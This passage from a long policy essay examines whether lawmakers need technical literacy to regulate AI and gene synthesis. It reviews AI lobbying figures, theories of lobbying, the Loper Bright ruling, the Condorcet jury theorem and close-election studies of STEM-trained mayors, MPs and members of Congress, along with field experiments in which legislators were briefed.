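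When specialists agree, as they do about the amino acid error in the Minnesota bill, a sponsor only has to ask one of them and accept the answer.

### Experts with something to gain

The best-informed witness on an AI bill often works for a company that the bill would regulate. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation points out in Transformer that Nvidia has many chip experts and a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. The same pattern has long existed in medicine. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well, but it would still be a mistake to ignore the sponsor.

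Companies have also been spending more to reach lawmakers. The table shows spending on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025. The Anthropic figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The others come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

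| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% |

The six totals add up to about $64 million, but they cover every subject on which the companies lobbied, and Meta, for example, lobbies Congress on many issues besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tries to isolate AI and finds almost $130 million in fees to outside lobbying firms in 2025. That figure leaves out the companies' own lobbyists and includes some work on other subjects, because firms do not have to say how much of a fee was for AI. The two measures overlap, so adding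 them together would count some spending twice.

Spending has risen further in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in six months than in the whole of 2025. Early in the year, Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table, more than one for every two members of Congress. Part of their work is teaching, and a software industry lobbyist says in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that demand for education about AI "has shot through the roof".

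These totals don't show that lobbyists change anyone's mind. Researchers have long known that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to persuade or to buy votes. Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying works as a subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, so a lobbyist gives an ally research, political intelligence and labour, and the ally gets more done on their shared issue.

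The way a lobbyist helps an office affects how much of that help goes to the lobbyist's bill. Suppose an office has 60 staff hours a week and spends 10 on an AI bill and 50 on everything else. If a lobbyist hands over research that would have taken the office 12 hours, the office has the equivalent of 72 hours. If it divides them in the same proportion as before, the AI bill gets 12 hours, only 2 more than before, and the other 10 extra hours go to other issues. If the lobbyist instead matches each hour the office spends on the bill with an hour of help, and the office still spends 10, the bill gets 20. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles this matching arrangement, because a lobbyist cannot introduce an amendment without a member's time and cooperation.

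The theory fits the older evidence better than vote-buying does. One careful study of farm bills in 1985 and 1990 suggested that farm groups bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 and $130. Hall and Deardorff found these sums too small to be plausible prices for votes. Serlin and You (2026), who study trade policy, also find that much of the evidence on how lobbying works conflicts with the idea of a straightforward exchange. But AI companies and investors now also spend far larger sums on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that a small number of them gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to similar groups. A member who fears that kind of money may vote against their own judgement, and technical knowledge would not prevent this.

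Under the subsidy theory, a legislator needs technical knowledge mainly to check the work of allied lobbyists. Hall and Deardorff regard outright deception as uncommon, since a lobbyist caught lying loses access, but they concede that a lobbyist and a legislator who share a goal may disagree on the details. For example, a member who wants DNA screening and a company that sells screened DNA are natural allies, but the company may prefer a definition that burdens its competitors more than itself. The member has no reason to suspect bad faith and could easily accept the wording without working out whom it covers.

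### Rival lobbies and federal agencies

One reply is that experts with competing interests check each other's claims. Record companies and music publishers oppose AI companies on copyright and can afford to lobby against them. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more for AI-related work in 2025 than Anthropic or Apple did, according to Bloomberg Government. AI companies also disagree among themselves, and POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight. If each side points out the other's errors, a member might learn the truth even though all the experts are biased.

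That can happen at a hearing with well-chosen witnesses. It is less likely in a member's office because, according to Hall and Deardorff, each side lobbies its own allies, so the two seldom lobby the same legislator. Copyright is also an unusually favourable case because there is a rich industry on each side. The people who might be harmed by a badly tested model or a poorly screened DNA order are scattered, and most do not know they have a stake in the bill.

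Congress could instead leave the technical questions to federal agencies, which employ specialists and answer to an elected president. For 40 years the courts made this easier through the doctrine from the 1984 *Chevron* case, which required judges to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, although they can still consider the agency's view. In dissent, Justice Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident ruling on when an "alpha amino acid polymer" is a protein. The majority replied that Congress expects courts to deal with technical questions in statutes, and that judges can draw on the agency's experience.

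The Supreme Court's ruling still allows Congress to delegate, though people who cite it as a reason for technically competent lawmakers sometimes overstate its effect. If a statute gives an agency discretion, judges must respect that choice, within constitutional limits, and check only that the agency stays inside its authority and reasons properly. In a report for Congress, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, Barczewski (2024) suggests that legislators may respond with more specific statutes or with more express delegations. The gene synthesis bill S. 3741 delegates expressly by directing the Secretary of Commerce to write the regulations.

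An express delegation can take a single sentence, and writing it requires no biology, but somebody has to notice which terms will be disputed. If a bill on DNA orders doesn't address chemically altered sequences or specify who decides whether they count, a judge may end up deciding. *Loper Bright* has therefore made anticipating such gaps more valuable, mostly for the staff and lawyers who write bills and the committee members who review them, but it gives the average member little new reason to learn biology.

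### Costly mistakes and short deadlines

The Brennan Center blames some expensive failures on a shortage of expertise in Congress. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras along the border, which Boeing built without adequate testing. There were signs of technical trouble by 2007, but members seem never to have raised them, and Boeing told Congress that year that the fence would use "proven technology". In 2009 Congress paid for hospitals to digitise their records without settling how hospitals would transfer them to one another, which slowed the $30 billion programme.

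Neither case concerns AI or biotechnology, and neither proves that technically literate members would have done better. The government department that ran the fence project knew the technology far better than any member did, yet it didn't cancel the project until 2011. Still, a member would have needed very little engineering knowledge to ask whether anyone had tested the equipment in the desert. They mainly needed to know that pieces of equipment that work separately may fail when a contractor connects them.

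The case for acting quickly draws on *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge. He argued that governments can easily change a technology's course when it is new, but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. AI leaves lawmakers less time than most technologies. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated in 2024, if a bill takes 16 months to pass, developers will by then need only a quarter as much computing to get the same performance as when it was introduced.

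The speed at which the technology changes can also count against technical training, because what members learn goes out of date. A member who took a course on chatbots in 2023 would have learned little about models that work through a problem at length before answering. It may be wiser to pass general rules that apply to any kind of model. These could require companies to report serious accidents, let auditors in and pay for the damage they cause. Collingridge might have sympathised. He did not believe that better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and he advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse. California's yearly review of the definitions in its frontier AI law follows that advice.

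Ideas go out of date more slowly than facts, however. The arithmetic of false positives will be the same in ten years. Even Collingridge's advice takes some technical understanding to apply, because a legislator has to see which decisions are reversible. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose parameters it has published, because other people have copies. A regulator can tell a DNA supplier to change its screening next week, but may never find all the synthesis machines that laboratories have already bought.

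Lack of knowledge is also only one cause of delay. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, few of which have any chance of passing. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, says in Axios that Congress has limited capacity and that AI has become "the bucket where everything gets dumped". Teaching members about AI would use some of their limited time. High stakes and short deadlines are good reasons to get technical advice early, but they do not show that members must supply it themselves.

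### Should every member be technically literate?

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 offers the best mathematical case for raising the knowledge of every member. Suppose 101 members vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with probability *p*, and they judge independently. The chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

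*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>101 − *k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101.

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from 101. The table gives the result for several values of *p*, and for members who follow briefings instead of judging independently.

| How the 101 members decide | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
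| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| All follow one briefing that is right 55% of the time | 55% |
| Three equal groups follow three independent briefings, each right 55% of the time | 57% |
| All follow one briefing that is right 90% of the time | 90% |

If members judge independently, a small improvement in each member's judgment has a large effect on the legislature's decisions. Raising each member's chance of being right from 45 to 55 percent makes the majority vote usually right instead of usually wrong. On this model, a modest gain in technical literacy across many members could do more good than having one brilliant member.

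Real legislatures differ greatly from the model. Most members follow a party or a committee, so a chamber of 101 may contain only two or three independent judgements. Dividing the members among three mediocre briefings is hardly better than giving them all the same one, and improving the briefing helps far more. A single source that is right 90 percent of the time is more reliable than a majority vote of 101 independent members who are each right 55 percent of the time. Independence also doesn't help when most people make the same natural mistake. Most British MPs got the question about a positive virus test wrong, and adding more MPs would only have made a wrong majority more likely.

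A course for all members would have mixed effects on these numbers. It would probably make each member more accurate, but members who learned AI from the same teacher would share that teacher's errors. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it can't help decide how much quiet the Grand Canyon should have.

### Knowledge and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if better-informed members would make better decisions, this would not give them any right to make decisions for others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he called the inference from greater knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He argues that authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. He adds that any group selected for its education may share biases that nobody has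 identified, so its extra knowledge might not lead to better decisions.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher unconnected with the Brennan Center, takes the other side in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a jury. A defendant could justly complain if the jurors ignored the evidence or failed to understand it, because their verdict can take away the defendant's freedom. Governments also impose their decisions by force, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent decision-makers. He is willing to consider giving more political power to people who know more. He writes mainly about voters, but the principle would cover legislators too.

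A legislature that wanted every member to be literate could follow Brennan and set a test for candidates. A test no harder than the pollsters' coin question could have removed nearly half the House of Commons. Constituents had chosen those members for other reasons, and somebody would have had to decide that those reasons mattered less than understanding probability. The people who wrote the test would also gain power over who could stand. In Transformer, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute describes Congress as a legislature of amateurs. He does not mean this as an insult, because representatives are supposed to come from different backgrounds.

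Estlund's objection does not apply to training for members who have already won their seats. Their authority comes from the election, and learning about AI helps them use it well. Brennan's comparison with jurors also supports training. Witnesses ordinarily explain the evidence to jurors and a judge explains the law, and courts do not require jurors to have a degree in forensic science. A legislature can offer courses and good briefings to every member, and voters can punish members who ignore them. This is a reasonable aim, but it is a much weaker position than saying that a technologically illiterate member should not be voting.

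### A few experts, or a capable institution

Electing some expert members is easier to reconcile with democracy, if they win their seats like everyone else. It also fits Krehbiel's division of labour, in which a chamber needs only a few specialists whose aims match its own. Myers and Coffé found that 17 percent of British MPs with degrees in the 2015–2017 parliament had studied a STEM subject, compared with 46 percent of UK students graduating in 2019. If STEM's share of degrees has grown since most MPs were students, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortage, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

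Parties could reduce the gap by recruiting more scientists as candidates, and nobody would lose the right to stand. Estlund's objection applies again if the chamber reserves seats for scientists, or lets only members with a technical degree sit on the committee that handles AI. It could also apply without such a rule. If only one member understands gene synthesis and the others defer to that member, the chamber keeps the formal power to overrule its expert but has little ability to use it. Adding a second knowledgeable member, preferably from another party, would be a better safeguard than finding a single member with more expertise.

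Expert members may also have interests of their own. A former biotechnology executive could own shares in a company that sells DNA, and a scientist may sincerely overrate the value of research funding. Myers and Coffé hope for "passionate and knowledgeable STEM advocates" in Parliament. Such advocates are useful in a debate about research budgets, but other members would want more neutral advice on whether to impose a new restriction on scientists.

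Most people who complain about ignorant lawmakers recommend a more capable institution. Carter proposed a technical advice body for both chambers, more scientists on committees and in members' offices, enough money to hire them, and shorter reports from outside experts. The Brennan Center recommends much the same. These remedies fit the premises well because permanent staff can build up knowledge over many bills, compare what rival companies say, and report to members of both parties. The staff claim no right to rule, since members still vote. Kosar wants a "broker" who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told", which a member cannot easily learn from a friendly lobbyist.

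But advisers have influence that no voter gave them, because members can choose only among the options their advisers present. Members must also know enough to use the advice. The evidence about Boeing's fence was available in 2007, but better staffing would have helped Congress use it only if someone on a committee had seen why it mattered and asked Boeing to explain.

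## Whether lawmakers trained in science make different policy

Electing more scientists would improve laws only if they decide differently from their colleagues. Most of the evidence on this comes from mayors, because a country has thousands of towns to compare and official statistics already record their deaths and spending. A national legislature passes one law at a time, and nobody can see what different members would have passed.

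### How a close-election comparison works

To test whether engineers make better mayors in an epidemic, a researcher can compare towns where an engineer barely won with towns where one barely lost. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. If the races were close enough for chance to decide them, the two groups of towns should be much alike in everything except who became mayor. Comparing all the towns run by engineers with all the others would be misleading, because richer towns might both elect more engineers and have better hospitals.

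The table shows an invented country where engineers ran against non-engineers in several hundred towns.

| Engineer's margin over the rival | Mayor | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| −15 points | Non-engineer | 96 |
| −5 points | Non-engineer | 88 |
| +5 points | Engineer | 74 |
| +15 points | Engineer | 66 |

Towns run by engineers had 22 fewer deaths per 100,000 on average (70 against 92). But on both sides of the table, deaths fall by 0.8 for every extra point of the engineer's margin, which suggests that towns keener on engineers were healthier anyway. Extending the upper trend to an exact tie gives 84 deaths, and extending the lower one gives 78. The gap of 6 is the estimated effect of electing the engineer. If *Y* is the death rate and *m* the margin,

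effect = lim<sub>*m*↓0</sub> E[*Y* | *m*] − lim<sub>*m*↑0</sub> E[*Y* | *m*].

Exact ties are rare, so the researcher has to choose how wide a margin counts as close. A narrow margin leaves few towns, which makes chance errors large, but widening it brings in towns that resemble each other less.

Even a perfect estimate would not give the effect of the engineering degree itself. *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (Marshall 2024) reports that more than a hundred published articles use close races to compare politicians, and gives two reasons for caution. First, people with engineering degrees also differ in other ways, such as the policies they prefer. Second, the comparison includes only close races. If voters like engineers, an engineer who barely wins probably has some weakness or faced a rival with other strengths.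 Suppose the degree adds five points to a candidate's vote share. A rival who ties with the engineer has made up those five points somehow, perhaps by having run a hospital for ten years, and that experience may save more lives than the degree. The comparison could then show no benefit from engineering even if there is one.

*Seeing Like a District*, a reply to Marshall, accepts that the method does not isolate a single trait but defends it as a way to learn what happens when a place elects one type of candidate over another. That is the right comparison for a party considering recruiting more engineers, since it would get their other traits along with their training. It is much less useful to a legislature considering teaching its members statistics, because a course would leave their other traits unchanged.

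### Mayors in the pandemic

*When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023) compares Brazilian towns where a candidate with a STEM background narrowly won the 2016 mayoral election with towns where one narrowly lost. A STEM background meant a STEM degree and at least six months in a STEM job. Medicine did not count, and most of the STEM mayors were civil or agroforestry engineers. The main sample has 98 towns, 44 of which elected the STEM candidate.

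The researchers estimate that electing the STEM candidate prevented 103 COVID-19 deaths and 376 hospital admissions per 100,000 people between March and November 2020. They credit this to public health rules, such as compulsory masks, which they think STEM mayors were more willing to adopt. Both estimates are statistically significant, but they are so large that they are hard to believe. The average town in the sample had only 87 deaths per 100,000, fewer than the number supposedly prevented. A reduction that large is just possible if the towns where the STEM candidate barely lost were hit unusually hard.

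They recorded whether each town restricted public transport as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and estimated that a STEM mayor raised this figure by 1.16, or 116 percentage points. This is impossible, because the figure can't rise by more than 100 points. They also estimated that STEM mayors made a mask rule 55 points more likely, though 91 percent of the towns under other mayors that answered the survey already had one. The simple average death rate was actually higher under STEM mayors, at 95 per 100,000 compared with 80 under other mayors, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

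The likely cause is the small sample. Only about 35 towns had races close enough to be included in the main estimate, and most of the estimates on public health rules use even fewer. With so few towns, one or two unusual ones near the tie can greatly tilt the fitted lines. The classification of candidates is also uncertain, because the researchers found degree information for only 188 of 401 candidates and used a machine-learning program to guess the rest. Statistical significance does little to rule out this kind of error. Another close-election study found, with statistical significance, that winning made US governors live five to ten years longer. The statistics blog post *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) rejects that result, partly on grounds of common sense.

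Dos Passos and Cubillos do not call for more scientists as mayors. They suggest that giving politicians research findings directly might achieve as much.

*The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini, 2025) covers far more towns but tests a broader trait, whether the mayor has a university degree in any subject. It compares mayors with and without a degree in 2,545 Italian towns where only one of the top two candidates had one. The outcome is excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes minus the number that a statistical model predicted from earlier years. Unlike official COVID-19 counts, this measure does not depend on how much testing each area did.

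In the first wave, from 11 March to 5 May 2020, electing the graduate reduced excess deaths by an estimated 60 per 100,000, compared with an average of 93. It also made a town 15.5 percentage points less likely to have any excess deaths. The towns showed no such difference before the pandemic, as one would expect if they were otherwise alike. The main estimate includes races with margins of up to 21 points, which are not close, but narrowing the limit to about 10 points and adjusting for the towns' characteristics gives an even larger effect.

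Mattioli and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in the second wave, from autumn 2020 to spring 2021. They think that national and regional governments had taken over most decisions by then and that mayors had learned from each other. The evidence for a disappearance is weak for the death rate. The second-wave estimate is 26 fewer deaths per 100,000, with a standard error of 57. It differs from the first-wave estimate by about 35, and the standard error of that difference is roughly √(28.6² + 57.0²), or 64. The evidence is stronger for the simpler measure of whether a town had any excess deaths, on which the two waves differ by 21 percentage points, about twice the standard error.

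The researchers also checked whether the graduates' success was due to some other trait. They dropped the races in which the candidates also differed in sex, then did the same for age, experience, ideology and populism, and the effect remained each time. But they could only check traits that official records contain. They treat a degree as a sign of wider leadership ability and do not claim that what mayors learned at university saved lives.

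Their paper ends with a calculation that Italy would have had 20,000 fewer excess deaths in the first wave if its mayors without degrees had "possessed different characteristics". This applies an estimate from evenly divided towns to every town in the country, so it is best read as an illustration of scale.

A pandemic also tests politicians under unusual conditions. In March 2020 an Italian mayor had days to act and little guidance, and the results showed within weeks. A legislator considering a bill on gene synthesis has months to decide, with help from a committee and a research service, and may never find out whether the law prevented an attack. If Mattioli and colleagues are right that education matters most when institutions offer the least help, it should matter less in a well-staffed legislature.

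### Mayors in ordinary years

Better-educated mayors have a less impressive record in normal times. In *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics*, Bastos and Sánchez (2023) studied 3,480 Brazilian mayoral elections in 2000 and 2004 in which a university graduate faced a non-graduate. Graduates moved about 0.9 percent of the budget from transport to planning. Their towns' schools had slightly smaller classes and somewhat more teachers with a secondary education, but pupils were no less likely to drop out or fall behind.

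Some results were worse under graduates. The share of children under two with diarrhoea rose from about 4.9 to 5.3 percent, and local income per person was 5 percent lower in the mayor's last year. Bastos and Sánchez conclude that the graduates' spending choices were inefficient, but this evidence is too weak to support that. They tested 37 measures, each for the whole term and again for the final year, for a total of 74 tests. At their 10 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about seven apparent effects, and they found ten. Only the cut in transport spending is strong in both periods.

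The table sets the main results side by side. The last column allows about two standard errors in each direction.

| Study | Outcome | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dos Passos and Cubillos, STEM mayors | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 | 103 fewer | 25 to 181 fewer |
| Mattioli and colleagues, graduates | Excess deaths per 100,000, first wave | 60 fewer | 4 to 116 fewer |
| Mattioli and colleagues, graduates | Excess deaths per 100,000, second wave | 26 fewer | 137 fewer to 86 more |
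| Bastos and Sánchez, graduates | Share of budget spent on transport | 0.9 points lower | 0.3 to 1.5 points lower |
| Bastos and Sánchez, graduates | Local income per person, final year | 5% lower | 11% lower to 2% higher |

Bastos and Sánchez have a sensible explanation for why graduates did no better. Voters in a close race rate the two candidates about equally, so a non-graduate who gets that far probably has useful skills from elsewhere. This is Marshall's problem of compensating strengths, so the study does not prove that a degree is worthless, but it does suggest that a party gains little by preferring a graduate to an equally popular non-graduate.

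The best-known sceptical study, *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016) by the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu, reaches a similar conclusion with other evidence. It compared graduates with non-graduates among national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors. The graduates did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or do better in elections, and they were no less likely to be corrupt. Mattioli and colleagues discount it as a study of Latin American legislators in routine times. They are right that it doesn't cover emergencies, but it isn't limited to one region or one kind of office.

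The evidence on national leaders is disputed. In an earlier study, Besley and colleagues used cases where a leader died in office or left because of terminal illness, so the timing of the change was close to random. According to Bastos and Sánchez, they found some evidence that economies grew faster under highly educated leaders.

This evidence shows little about the effect of scientific training in particular. Of the mayoral studies, only the one by Dos Passos and Cubillos isolates people with a STEM background, and its numbers are the least reliable.

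### Scientists in the House of Commons

Unlike a mayor, who can order people to wear masks, an ordinary MP can only vote, propose and persuade. Scientific training could therefore change what an MP wants without changing any law.

The most relevant study of legislators, Mark Goodwin's *Political Science?* (2015), examines how MPs voted on Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which later allowed ministers to permit mitochondrial donation. The Act affected scientists' own work because it set rules for research and treatment with human embryos. According to The Conversation's *Stacking Parliament with scientists isn’t the only way to improve policy*, 54 of the 649 MPs who could vote had a background in science or medicine. Across 20 votes, they behaved no differently from other members of their parties. They were no more likely to resist limits on research, to turn up, or to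 vote against the majority of their party, even when party leaders left members free to choose.

With only 54 scientists to compare, Goodwin could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points on any one vote. On an evenly split vote, the standard error of the gap between the scientists and the other 595 is √(0.25/54 + 0.25/595), or about 7 points.

The scientists may also have had their influence before the votes. Scientifically trained MPs had examined the proposals at unusual length and strongly influenced the committee's recommendations. If other members then followed the committee, as we would expect from cue-taking, scientists and non-scientists would vote alike because the scientists had been persuasive. We cannot tell from a comparison of votes whether this happened or scientific training had no effect, but the comparison does show that the scientists did not form a bloc of their own.

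Evidence from Switzerland shows a similar result for education in general. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* compares how members of the Swiss National Council and citizens voted on a law about such research. Members were about 12 percentage points less likely to support the law, but education made no difference to how either group voted.

Training may have more effect on which subjects MPs take up. In *The impact of a STEM background on MPs' legislative behaviour*, Myers and Coffé (2021) studied private members' bills in the 2015–2017 parliament, where 93 MPs had a STEM degree. Individual MPs put these bills forward without the government, and few become law. There is no official record of MPs' earlier occupations, according to an article on an LSE blog, so researchers have to compile their own lists and decide which jobs count.

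MPs with a STEM background were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on a STEM subject. But those with both a STEM degree and a STEM job devoted 35 percent of their proposals to STEM subjects, compared with 25 percent for MPs without that background. The difference appeared among co-sponsors, who add their names to a bill, but not among the MPs who presented one. Myers and Coffé suggest that other MPs may recruit scientists as co-sponsors to make a bill look more expert. If so, part of the difference comes from colleagues' requests rather than the scientists' own initiative.

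In Myers and Coffé's summary, *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*, a STEM degree raised women's chance of proposing at least one STEM bill to 72 percent and lowered men's to 30 percent. The subject of the bills probably explains some of this difference. Of the 58 STEM bills, 38 concerned the life sciences, mostly health care, and about one in eight women MPs had worked in that field, compared with 3 percent of the men.

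So an MP's field seems to matter more than a STEM background in general. Myers and Coffé measured only how many of an MP's bills were about science, and did not judge whether scientists wrote better bills.

### Technically trained members of Congress

No study of this kind covers votes on AI. Congress has too few members with technical training for a useful statistical comparison, but their records can help show whether people who understand a technology agree on what to do about it.

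Three members of the House of Representatives stand out for their technical training. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, studied computer science before he became a lawyer. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who spent more than twenty years at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory.

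Obernolte and Lieu started from different positions on who should regulate AI. In 2023 Lieu called for a dedicated federal agency and proposed a national commission on how to regulate the technology. He also co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Obernolte preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for AI in medical devices. Knowing how a model works helps answer part of this question, such as whether the same fault could appear in a medical device and a car, but not how large the federal government should be.

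Obernolte and Lieu could still work together, and in 2024 they led a House task force on AI that included Foster. Its report that December made 89 recommendations and broadly favoured regulation by sector. Five months later, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Obernolte defended the pause and voted for the bill, while Lieu and Foster voted against it. Their votes are weak evidence of what they thought about AI, because the bill also dealt with taxes and health care and no Democrat voted for it. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause, so Obernolte also disagreed on this point with nearly every senator in his own party.

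Foster has concentrated on hardware. In May 2025 he and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking where advanced AI chips are after export, to make smuggling to China harder. One method is for a server to send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A physicist can see at once that this would work in principle, but Tom Cotton, who sponsored the Senate version, is a lawyer, so sponsoring the bill did not require scientific training.

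Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and former car dealer, began studying machine learning at a university in his seventies while serving in Congress. In 2025 he and Obernolte sponsored a bill to give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power and data for AI work. They have since backed separate proposals on frontier models, with Obernolte supporting the original FRONTIER Act and Beyer supporting the SAFE AI Act.

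Training may help explain why these members took up AI early, and why Foster turned to chips, but they disagree about how strictly to regulate. The strictest ideas also don't come only from members with technical training. Adam Schiff, who proposed the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, is a lawyer and former prosecutor.

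## What happens when lawmakers are given technical information

Voters decide how many scientists sit in a legislature, but researchers can randomly choose which legislators receive a fact sheet or a meeting request. In these field experiments, the legislators who receive the information differ from the rest only by chance, so hidden strengths do not distort the results as they can in comparisons based on close elections. The main experiments measured clicks, support for bills or the adoption of a policy, but not whether legislators understood a technology any better afterwards.

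### Emails about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to AI lawmaking. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send one email to each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, inviting them to a webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as either a matter of international competition or an ethical issue. According to their summary of the study, one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

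The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised this engagement by 28 percent compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Both are relative increases, so if 10 percent of offices had engaged with the background email, about 12.8 percent would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4 percent with the story. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.6 points, so stories did as well as expert information but not clearly better. The ethical and competitive versions also did equally well.

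This experiment is much stronger evidence than the same researchers' survey on AI, which about 2 percent of those invited answered. Offices that ignored the email still counted in the experiment, so a low response could not distort the comparison. But the experiment measured clicks, which may have come from aides, and an office that opened the fact sheet could still have opposed every AI bill that year. Some of the increase may also have occurred because a fact sheet or a story is more inviting than an organisation's website.

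Attention also does not guarantee support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Advocacy groups may therefore need different emails depending on whether they want legislators' attention or their votes.

Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, although legislatures with few staff most need outside information. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, when many state AI bills still had support from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues report that bipartisan cooperation has since become harder and that lobbying on AI is better coordinated, so the same email might get less engagement today.

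### Briefings on real bills

Adam Zelizer got much closer to actual lawmaking by working as an unpaid intern in an unnamed southern US state legislature. He worked for the veterans' caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' issues. In 2015 he briefed 76 legislators on veterans' bills, an experiment he reports in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018). He randomly picked four of the experiment's 16 bills for each legislator, which gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without one.

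Each bill got a one-page report and a short discussion of the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that ended once a student had taken a set number of credits. Students training as military officers had to take extra courses, so they could lose the scholarship up to two semesters early. The bill would have stopped counting those courses toward the limit, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The briefings explained what a clause would do, which is part of technological literacy, though none of this is technical in the way gene synthesis is.

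Zelizer then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. They cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10. That amounts to roughly 16 extra cosponsorships from 304 briefings, or one for every 19. Zelizer thought the briefings did more than make legislators aware that the bills existed, because the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, where every member would have heard of them.

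A briefing that raises support for a bill does not necessarily improve legislators' judgment. The scholarship bill was easy to like but failed, probably because of its cost. The bills were also popular and had little organised opposition, unlike many AI bills. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Zelizer compared his results with experiments in which voters contacted their legislators about a bill. Contact from voters raised support by 10 to 15 points, about three times as much as a briefing, although the bills and the measures of support differed.

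One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer criticized it in his briefings. Of the legislators he had not briefed on that bill, 93 percent voted for it, compared with 76 percent of those he had. These percentages are consistent with 51 of 55 legislators and 16 of 21, so the gap depends on three or four people. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the experiment, which makes it more likely that the gap arose by chance.

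Still, this is the only result in the experiment that involves legislators turning against a faulty text, and the sponsor had already corrected the error before the floor vote. Some of the briefed legislators may have been voting against a fault that was no longer there. They knew about the error because Zelizer had told them, and a legislator who could read the clause without help would have had a better chance of noticing the correction.

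The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on the rest. Zelizer (2018) concludes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that information increased polarisation because it helped legislators act on their existing leanings. Discussion among members may work differently. In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings, and support for those bills rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's.

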